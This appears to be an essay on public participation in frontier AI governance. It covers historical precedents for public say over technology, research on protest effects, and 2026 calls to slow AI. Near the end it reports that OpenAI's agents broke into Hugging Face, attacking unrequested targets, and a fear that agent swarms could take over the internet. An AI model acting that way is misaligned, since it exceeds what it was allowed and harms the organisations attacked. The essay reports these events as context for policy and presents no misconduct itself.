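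Colombia gave people nine days to comment on its draft plan. It published the final plan six days after the deadline, without changing the draft's structure or content. Australia did much better. It held an eight-week consultation, a series of round tables and an online town hall for 345 people, and published a response linking particular comments to actions, including a temporary group of expert advisers. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy because of what it heard, which seems a little harsh on Australia.

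Even Australia's process was slow compared with AI development. The government published its interim response 33 weeks after opening the consultation. At the pace of mid-2026, a leading company would release five to eight models in that time. People also have little reason to expect their comments to matter. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

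Experts who want urgent action often leave the public out as well. Landemore, a political theorist who proposes a worldwide public consultation on AI, notes that "We Must Act Now" addresses economists, policymakers and technology leaders. It mentions society once, as the beneficiary. Landemore also criticises *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of a race to superintelligence, for treating the public as a population for others to protect.

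The signatories could fairly reply that they were telling their own colleagues what to do, and that such a short text doesn't rule out asking everyone else. But they also want institutions that "steer AI in a direction that complements humans", and economists have no special authority to choose that direction. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, told critics that the industry's current aim amounts to displacing people from meaningful work. People who do that work presumably have views on which parts of it are meaningful. The statement's main example of a risk is job losses, which people can judge from experience far more easily than a loss of control, so it is hard to justify leaving the public out for lack of expertise.

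*Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration published by The Elders, comes slightly closer. In March, its signatories, who include former presidents and prime ministers, asked governments to show an urgency that reflects "both scientific evidence and public concern". That makes public opinion a reason for governments to act, but governments would still make the decisions.

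### Plenty of talk, few decisions

People often talked about AI in 2026. Pew Research Center found that 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about it and that 47% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Senators heard 15 hours of testimony at the hearings Leach studied, and Cochrane and Acemoglu argued on a social network that anyone can join. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists a growing number of more careful exercises, such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels.

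All of this adds up to a substantial amount of public talk, but much of it isn't deliberation. Even deliberation gives the public influence only if a decision-maker has to take notice of it.

| Setting | Do ordinary people take part? | Do participants weigh reasons together? | Does it lead to a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument on social media | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Senate hearings, 2023–24 | No | To some extent | It could lead to a law |
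| Government consultations | A few | Mostly not, since they write separately | Officials decide what to use |
| The Harvard event | Yes | Yes, briefly | No |
| Local votes on data centres | Yes | Some do, during the campaign | Usually |

The Senate hearings are the closest the United States has come to a formal debate on frontier AI. Leach lists all 21 witnesses, none of whom testified simply as a member of the public. Eight were current executives of technology companies, and the others were mostly academics, former employees of such companies and people from the media business, along with one state official.

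Political theorists have a better version of the objection. *Deliberative Systems*, edited by John Parkinson and Jane Mansbridge (2012), collects arguments that a whole society can deliberate even if no single meeting does everything. Activists raise a problem, journalists check the claims, friends argue, and legislators eventually vote, without any group of citizens having to meet for a weekend.

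That is a sensible standard, but it requires people's conclusions to reach whoever makes the decision. In Ohio, residents complained about data centres, collected signatures and forced a vote. Complaints about superintelligence mostly reach politicians and companies that are free to ignore them.

### Which explanations fit best

All of the explanations predict busy campaigns over data centres and much smaller ones over extinction, so this contrast can't show which explanation is right. A data centre is close to people's homes, has effects they can already see, looks possible to stop, and is worth an hour of a neighbour's time. In many towns it was also on the ballot. Organisers of a citizens' panel could separate some of the causes by randomly varying whether invitations offer payment and whether they promise a binding result, then comparing how many people accept. Until someone runs such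 an experiment, any ranking of the explanations is partly a matter of judgement.

The lack of a forum is the best-supported explanation for why public deliberation is thin. It is directly observable, and it explains why the public is missing from discussions that experts and executives hold despite facing the same uncertainty. But it comes close to restating the problem, so it does not explain why no government has created a forum with real influence over frontier AI.

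A collective action problem also helps explain why public deliberation about irreversible change is thin. Few people would think it worth an hour of their time to demand a forum for it, while a company may be willing to spend millions to avoid one. Australia's consultation received 510 submissions, which suggests that a reasonably good consultation won't attract many people by itself, although Australians might have responded differently if the result had been binding.

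The third explanation is that the danger feels distant. Researchers have shown convincingly that people rank extinction below everyday problems and pay little attention to its scale and permanence, but they haven't shown that making the danger feel closer would lead many people to deliberate about AI.

The belief that AI is inevitable ranks fourth among the explanations because the best evidence for it comes from senators and industry witnesses. It may matter a great deal among the people who could set up a forum but don't. Among the public, it looks more like a result of having no influence than a cause of it, and most people think governments could reduce the risk.

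Timing comes last because it makes discussion harder for everyone, not just the public. But if Collingridge was right, people who wait for clear proof of danger before setting up a forum will have less left to decide when it opens.

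## What earlier technologies show about public participation

The public can be consulted about a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous. In 1976, when biologists still disagreed about how dangerous gene splicing was, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents, including a nun and a structural engineer, whether to let Harvard and MIT do it. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a nuclear power station. Americans voted on the nuclear arms race in 1982, and British governments consulted the public about human embryos in the 1980s and about genetically modified crops in 2003. Scholars have studied these five episodes closely, partly because they were unusual, so the episodes can suggest what gives the public influence but not how often consultation works.

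### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a group led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of work until they knew more about the hazards. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

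*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting that ended this pause, held at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. About 150 molecular biologists attended, and Berg had the final say on the invitations. Sixteen journalists could watch if they published nothing until it was over. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over". The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their safety rules for laboratories that received federal money.

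The scientists had shown unusual restraint by stopping their own work before it hurt anyone, but they also decided among themselves when to start again. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) questions whether the meeting was representative even of scientists. He thinks the discussion of biological weapons suffered because Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against them, wasn't there.

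The public became involved the following year, over Harvard's plan to renovate a laboratory. In February 1976 the university placed a small newspaper notice about a meeting on the renovation. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA and that few people came. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe. After a local paper reported their objections, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that on 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council later extended the moratorium to about seven months in all.

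The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose the members in a letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of experts, since the city faced the question only because experts disagreed, and few of them had an open mind. He chose residents instead, among them a doctor, a public health nurse, a businessman who had once been mayor, and the nun and the engineer.

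The board had seven, eight or nine members, depending on the account. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day (2026). One member, Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People, so the board wasn't entirely neutral, but in January 1977 its members agreed that the research should go ahead.

The NIH ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure. The board would allow experiments up to P3, but only under the NIH's rules and with a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. It wanted to ban the more dangerous experiments that needed P4. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*.

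The council voted unanimously to make the recommendations law, after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who favoured the research, argued that a ban would only drive scientists to "their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Her concern had some basis, because even under the milder rules the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took some gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain, to avoid delay.

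Scheffler argues that local regulation in Cambridge lasted and helped the biotechnology industry, whereas most historians have treated the Cambridge dispute as a brief local quarrel that national rules soon overtook. When Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, one of its executives favoured Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 worried residents came to a meeting and the city considered a ban. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own, and 130 companies now hold permits in Cambridge.

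That is good evidence that the rules didn't drive the industry away. It is weaker evidence that they attracted it, because Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Californian companies grew quickly while avoiding towns they expected to be strict.

### Austria's vote on Zwentendorf

Austria's main parties agreed in the 1960s to build nuclear power stations, which they expected to provide cheap electricity and jobs. The first was at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna. In the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region supported the plant and over 30% didn't mind either way, according to *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, Bayer's history of how Austria came to reject nuclear energy.

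The first opponents were conservationists, mostly from the political right, and left-wing groups joined them later. For years they had no effective way to influence the decision. In 1972 one opponent, Walter Soyka, came to a planning hearing with written authority to speak for more than 900 people, and police removed him. In 1976 the government held a series of information evenings to calm the public, but opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of the national press, which helped the movement grow.

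The public voted on the plant only once it was ready to start. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for switching it on. When the party withdrew its support, he called a referendum. *The AAI-Page* (1998), published in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, describes it as the world's first binding national vote on nuclear energy. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against starting the plant, on a turnout of 64%. The margin was about 30,000 votes, according to the House of Austrian History's *1974–1978*.

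Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and Zwentendorf never ran. The plant cost 14 billion schillings (about €1.02 billion), including years of upkeep, according to the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the referendum*. Trade unions organised a petition to reverse the ban in 1980, and the government tried and failed to arrange a second referendum in 1985. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, no major party wanted to try again.

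Bayer thinks party politics decided the vote, which Austrians often remember as a victory for a popular movement. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences instead of voting yes, and turnout was low in many places where the party was strong. Kreisky had also hinted at resigning if he lost, which may have persuaded some conservatives to vote no just to get rid of him. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE disputes this "Kreisky effect". It cites a 1980 survey of 1,500 people, taken when Kreisky's job was no longer at stake, in which 52.5% still opposed starting the plant. But Bayer reports that opinion moved clearly in favour of the plant between 1978 and 1986.

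The margin was 30,000 votes, so the result would have been reversed if about 15,000 people, or roughly one voter in 200, had changed sides. Several factors could each have changed that many votes. In Vorarlberg, a western province where 20,000 people had earlier marched against a planned Swiss reactor, 84% voted no, which is hard to explain by dislike of Kreisky alone. In Bayer's own account, campaigners still played an important part, because they made the plant controversial enough for a party to see an advantage in abandoning it.

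### The nuclear freeze

The danger in the third case was nuclear war, the closest of the five to the catastrophes some AI researchers fear. In 1980 the American arms control expert Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Under this "freeze", as under the conditional pause that Anthropic has proposed for AI, no party would have had to stop alone. The proposal gained a mass following after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and began a huge military build-up. Both arms control specialists who were out of power and radical pacifists supported it, according to Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012).

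The public got involved decades after the nuclear arms race began, but in enormous numbers. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. On 12 June, a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. The Arms Control Association puts it at nearly a million, while the history *Calling to Halt* says about three-quarters of a million. Campaigners collected 2.3 million signatures. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, Washington DC and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. About 18 million people voted on it, 10.7 million of them in favour, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

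These numbers are some evidence against the idea that people won't act against a distant catastrophe because one person's effort makes no difference. Filling in one more line on a ballot paper takes little effort, but travelling to New York takes a good deal. Nuclear weapons were also easier to imagine than superintelligence, because most people had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

The votes had no legal force, because towns and states had no power to block missiles and Congress didn't have to follow the results. The House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in 1982, according to Hewitt and Lawson's textbook. It passed a looser version in 1983, which the Senate blocked. Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted the freeze. The movement had been shrinking steadily since the New York march, according to *Remembering June 12*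 (The Nation, 2007).

In 1987, though, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, describes a long argument over who deserves the credit. Historians of Reagan mostly play down the political threat the freeze campaign posed to him, while former campaigners wrote much of the movement's history. Hewitt and Lawson say that demonstrations in America and Europe influenced Reagan. Internal documents show that White House staff took the campaign very seriously, but that may have changed how they presented their policy more than the policy itself. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, after the largest protests, and the treaty is hard to imagine without him. The campaign probably made arms talks more attractive to Reagan, but nobody has shown that it caused the treaty.

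### Genetically modified crops in Britain

By 2002 companies wanted to grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially in Britain. Environmental groups feared damage to wildlife and health, and many shoppers didn't want to eat the food. The government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", held mainly in the summer of 2003, and promised to take the public's views into account alongside those of its experts (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). The debate cost £500,000, and its steering group included supporters and opponents of GM crops as well as undecided people (New Statesman, 2003).

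People could come to public meetings, discuss the subject locally or online, and fill in a feedback form. They sent in about 37,000 forms, according to the Open University. That is one for every 1,600 people in Britain, about thirty times the response rate of Australia's consultation on responsible AI.

Most of those who took part opposed GM crops, but they had chosen to take part, and people with strong views are more likely to attend a meeting. A large response doesn't correct this. If the public were evenly split and opponents were nine times as likely as everyone else to send in a form, 90% of the forms would come from opponents, whether 370 people replied or 37,000.

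The organisers had expected this problem, so they also ran ten small discussion groups that met twice and excluded anyone who already knew a lot about GM crops or was involved in the dispute. They could then compare the two sets of views. Independent researchers who watched the whole process concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that a survey of the wider public found more mixed opinions. In that survey, 85% thought nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health, but 45% thought GM crops could benefit consumers and 56% thought they could help developing countries.

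The exaggeration was therefore about how strongly people felt and how united they were. The wider public was still very cautious. The survey researchers also thought the government's own statements around the time of the debate might have damaged it by encouraging people to believe that ministers had already decided.

In March 2004 the government approved one GM crop, a type of maize, with conditions. It refused GM sugar beet and oilseed rape after field trials suggested that growing them would harm wildlife. Bayer CropScience, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. No British farmer has grown a GM crop commercially since. The debate may have made strict conditions more likely, but it was only one of several pressures. The trials gave ministers a scientific reason to refuse two of the crops, and supermarkets had already stopped using GM ingredients because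 customers disliked them.

### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. IVF often left spare embryos, which researchers wanted to study. Some people objected to any such research because they believed embryos deserved the respect due to human life. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that others wanted to continue the research for as long as it was technically possible, and that the public became more critical of IVF after the initial excitement.

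In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Most of its sixteen members weren't scientists, and it included lawyers, a theologian and a social worker. Members of the public could send it evidence, but they couldn't vote on its advice. Hammond Browning (2015) studied the submissions in *Ethics, embryos and evidence* and describes the consultation as extensive.

In 1984 the committee proposed allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to go further, although three members opposed embryo research altogether. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that a line of cells called the primitive streak appears around day 14, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. People who thought life was sacred from conception didn't accept the 14-day limit as a moral boundary, but it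 was precise and an inspector could check it. According to BioEdge, Warnock later told an interviewer that the proposals got through Parliament only because they included a definite number.

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the 14-day limit became law. BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* recounts that Warnock thought the six years between the report and the law had helped by giving the public time to get used to the idea. Scientists and patients had also used those years to run a well-organised campaign called Progress, whose successor publishes BioNews. Both explanations are plausible, and the delay gave the campaign time to work.

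An American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979, after holding its own public meetings. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* says that both reports drew on broad consultation, including hundreds of letters from the public. But the American report led to no such law, as the Baker Institute (2022) points out. The two countries had consulted in similar ways and arrived at the same limit, but legislators in only one of them acted on it.

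For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to break the rule. Two teams, one British and one American, first came close in 2016, and both stopped before reaching the limit. The British regulator has since proposed extending the limit to 28 days because researchers might learn more about early pregnancy problems and congenital diseases, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

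### What gave the public influence

| Case | When the public entered | What power it had | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | It didn't | None | Scientists ended their own pause |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Before Harvard's laboratory opened | Residents advised a council that could ban the work | Research continued under stricter rules |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | After builders had finished the plant | A binding vote | The plant never ran |
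| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | Decades into the arms race | Advisory votes | No freeze, and a disputed effect on later treaties |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | Before commercial planting | A promise to take views into account | Ministers approved one crop, but nobody grew it |
| Warnock, 1982–90 | Four years after the first IVF birth | Evidence to a committee, then a vote in Parliament | Research is legal for up to 14 days |

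These results depended on whether people or their governments could block the technology, not on how many people took part. The freeze campaign had by far the most supporters but never got its freeze, while a handful of people in Cambridge rewrote the rules for two of the world's leading universities. Cambridge could stop work in laboratories within the city, Austrians could leave a power station switched off, and British ministers had to approve each GM crop before farmers could plant it. Vermont's town meetings had no such power over the federal government's arsenal.

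The public lost less by refusing a technology early, but it could still refuse late. Austrians stopped their plant at the last possible moment, and it cost them a billion euros. The 14-day limit barely restricted researchers for more than thirty years, because Parliament set it well beyond anything they could do. Early decisions can also be stricter than later ones. If the 1985 bill had had more parliamentary time, Britain might have banned research that its legislators chose to allow five years later.

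It also mattered whether officials had to respond to the participants' conclusions. In Cambridge, the councillors had asked for the board's report and had to vote on it in public. They could have rejected the board's advice, but they would have had to explain why, while a moratorium that annoyed two powerful universities was about to run out. In Britain, ministers only had to take the GM debate "into account", which left them free to decide almost anything.

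Giving the public influence didn't always stop the technology. In Cambridge and in the embryo debate, non-specialists let the research go ahead within limits. This should reassure AI companies that expect any public say to end in a ban, although these are only two cases, and in both the research was expected to bring medical benefits.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

*Scientific slop* (2026), an article about AI in genetics, is much more pessimistic. It argues that societies have restrained a technology only when it had substitutes, when there was little to gain by ignoring the restraint, or when regulators could control a single bottleneck, and concludes that AI meets none of these conditions. That seems right for a scientist using a chatbot to write a paper, but it is less convincing for frontier AI, which depends on data centres that American towns have already begun to refuse.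 However, a town that refuses a data centre has no say over which models the company trains elsewhere, so refusing sites gives the public much cruder control than Cambridge had over its laboratories.

**Funding.** After Asilomar, the NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the research. It couldn't enforce them on private companies, and Congress never passed a law to cover those companies. Cambridge wrote its rules into its public health law, which applied to Biogen as well as Harvard. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so governments can't discipline them by withholding grants. A government could require them to hold a licence, but it would need to pass a law to do so.

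A slow public process can work for a fast technology if developers wait for it. In Cambridge, the riskier research stopped during the seven-month moratorium while the board deliberated, so its members didn't have to keep up with changes in it. At the pace of mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have released five to seven models in that time, and 70 to 100 during the eight years from Warnock's appointment to the law. But it is far easier for a city council to persuade or force two universities to wait than it would be for any government to do so with companies in competing countries.

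**Other countries.** Austria's ban kept nuclear reactors out of the country but could not protect it from accidents abroad. In 1986 the wind carried radioactive material there from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. A country that voted against superintelligence would be similarly exposed to systems built elsewhere, and possibly more so. The 14-day limit on embryo research is more encouraging, since it spread to many countries without a treaty. The American team that stopped its experiments in 2016 was following an international norm, not a federal law. But the team had little to gain by growing an embryo for another day, while a company or country that kept training AI after its rivals stopped might hope to dominate the world economy.

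The 14-day limit on embryo research also worked because it was clear and easy to apply. No equally clear line separates today's AI from superintelligence. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year as methods improve, whereas day 14 always marks roughly the same stage of an embryo's growth. Legislators would have to keep changing the threshold, and companies would lobby them each time.

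A company can't take back a model whose weights it has published, and thieves could copy weights it meant to keep secret. Austrian politicians, by contrast, could reconsider their country's refusal for years because the nuclear plant was still standing. Recombinant bacteria are the closest parallel to AI models, since they too can multiply after they escape. For that reason, the Cambridge board insisted on a strain that would probably die outside the laboratory, which gave the city some protection even if a scientist made a mistake. Developers have no equally dependable way to make a stolen model useless.

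Recombinant DNA also turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, with no known public health crisis in fifty years. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a reason not to panic about AI. But Berg and the others couldn't have known it in 1974, and the precautions caused them some months of delay and some inconvenient travel. The safety record of a different technology is little evidence about whether AI systems will stay under control. The recombinant DNA case does suggest that people should be ready to relax a precaution once there is evidence that it's safe to do so, as the NIH began to do in 1978.

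## Whether protest and campaigning change AI policy

Austrian campaigners made a nuclear plant so controversial that a major party saw an advantage in abandoning it. PauseAI and similar groups hope to do the same to frontier AI. Some people who fear AI just as much think these groups will make a slowdown less likely.

### The dispute over strategy

PauseAI's leaders don't expect protest to work alone. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs four kinds of people. Citizens make the concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance, and change agents organise everyone else. Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI a change agent, though most people would take it for a rebel group because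 it marches. They say it marches to show politicians how many voters care. They also argue that those voters would help any serious safety law pass, even if governments never agreed to a pause.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that campaigners gain little by making modest demands. It notes that even SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, met fierce opposition, and the state's governor vetoed it in 2024. The paper recommends that campaigners instead try to move the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as acceptable, until it includes a pause.

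Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes a broad coalition, expects a popular movement to backfire. In a September 2025 essay quoted by Transformer, he predicted that it would "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals and tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism to work on AI safety, fears that passionate people who understand the subject poorly would take over any alliance, and cites the argument about data centres' water use as an example. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* states the critics' position in its title, but one reader replied there that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US seemed more credible than Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

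A campaign that treats every developer as an enemy could also take access away from people who work quietly with companies and officials. Safety researchers inside the labs, for example, have won computing power for work on alignment, and the British government's AI Security Institute has recruited technical staff from leading labs. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US thinks safety advocates trust the companies too much, and points out that oil companies such as Exxon lied about fossil fuels. But he shares the worry about polarisation. Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and he wants to stop the same thing happening to AI "at all costs".

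Relying on insiders doesn't avoid polarisation either, and so far a chief executive may have done more to divide the parties than any protester. Republicans seem to have become less worried about the pace of AI after President Trump attacked the company heads' warnings in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman".

### What studies of protest have found

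The effects of protests are hard to measure because large crowds gather where many people already agree with them. A district that has a big march and later votes the marchers' way might have voted that way anyway. Researchers can get around this problem by using rain, which keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. They can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that were just as likely to get rain but stayed dry.

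In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used differences in weather to study the effects of rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held in hundreds of places on 15 April 2009. Across more than 2,700 counties, dry weather led to larger rallies that day and more Republican votes in November 2010. Each extra protester brought in well over one extra vote. Members of Congress with large rallies in their districts also voted more conservatively afterwards.

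This is good evidence for the organisers' claim that visible crowds can change what politicians do. But the Tea Party worked by moving voters towards one party, which De Simone wants to avoid. It also brought out hundreds of thousands of people in one day, whereas the highest estimate for any AI march is about 1,000.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests shifted towards Democratic presidential candidates by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King, to estimate that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9% and probably decided that year's presidential election.

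PauseAI relies on letters at least as much as on protests. In *Call Your Legislator*, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) tested a similar method in Michigan. They randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and the contact raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by about 12 percentage points. Letters about frontier AI might well achieve less, because rich companies are more likely to lobby against AI regulation than against an anti-bullying bill.

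Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about more and less extreme protests. Extreme actions, such as blocking a road, reduced support for the movement.

Two of the same researchers found that radical tactics can help more moderate groups. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't produce this effect.

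These findings are compatible, since a blockade can reduce support for the group behind it while increasing support for more moderate groups in the same movement. This may have happened in Britain in 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. The study was not an experiment, so this is only a correlation. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, one of the researchers, also cites Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue. Moderate groups then won changes in policy.

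If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, and Maxime Fournes would be wrong to dismiss disruptive protest as counterproductive. But that would require people to tell the groups apart, and most have probably never heard of either. Someone who sees a blockade on the news may conclude that all AI protesters are a nuisance.

The evidence on whether violence helps a movement is mixed. In Simpson's experiments, tactics that included violence still helped the moderates, but Wasow found a backlash in a real election. Votes deserve more weight than answers to an online questionnaire, so PauseAI has good practical as well as moral reasons to keep its distance from people who throw petrol bombs.

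### Which AI issues move people

Social Change Lab has also tested which arguments about AI make people want to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and researchers then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. Research by the same organisation, seen by Transformer, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat.

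This supports Leicht's view that extinction is a poor cause to build a coalition on. Campaigners could talk about weapons first, but they might then win a weapons treaty that put no limits on what OpenAI could train.

The trial measured what people said they would do, and its average result is also a poor guide to the few who care most. One in 10,000 British adults would make a crowd of about 5,500, more than five times the largest AI march so far. A message that moves almost no one could therefore still produce a large protest, although it wouldn't win an election.

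### What changed in the summer and autumn of 2026

In under ten weeks, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI, the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace, and six companies signed safety commitments at the White House. Campaigners had been asking for something like this since 2023, but the commitments in the texts are much weaker than the headlines suggested.

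The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. They asked only for the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but CNN reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Landemore (2026), writing with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, also said they had called for Washington to back an international slowdown.

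Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he added that this didn't mean halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access that employees have, that developers in democracies then agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

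In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But he also proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is close to what some of the protesters outside his office want.

The White House accord of 29 September was weaker still. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no agency to supervise it, no test of whether an auditor is independent, and no duty to publish what auditors find. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

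| Text | What it asks for or promises | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Government support for developing ways to slow AI | None yet |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Evaluators inside companies, then agreed limits among democracies, then global talks | Slower if companies and governments coordinate |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards | No limit on pace |

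### What caused the change

Amodei wrote that two things other than public pressure had convinced him: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

The break-in also fits the timing of the other statements. OpenAI disclosed it about a week before the employees' letter appeared. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, cites hacks of companies by AI agents as the reason the question had become more urgent. Its signatories were elected politicians, whom PauseAI hopes to persuade with letters from voters.

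Fear inside the companies must also have played a part, because some of it came before the break-in. Khaleej Times' *'Risks are serious'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in early June. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman was talking about the "need" to slow down by late July. Jacob Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay, and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, had also just left.

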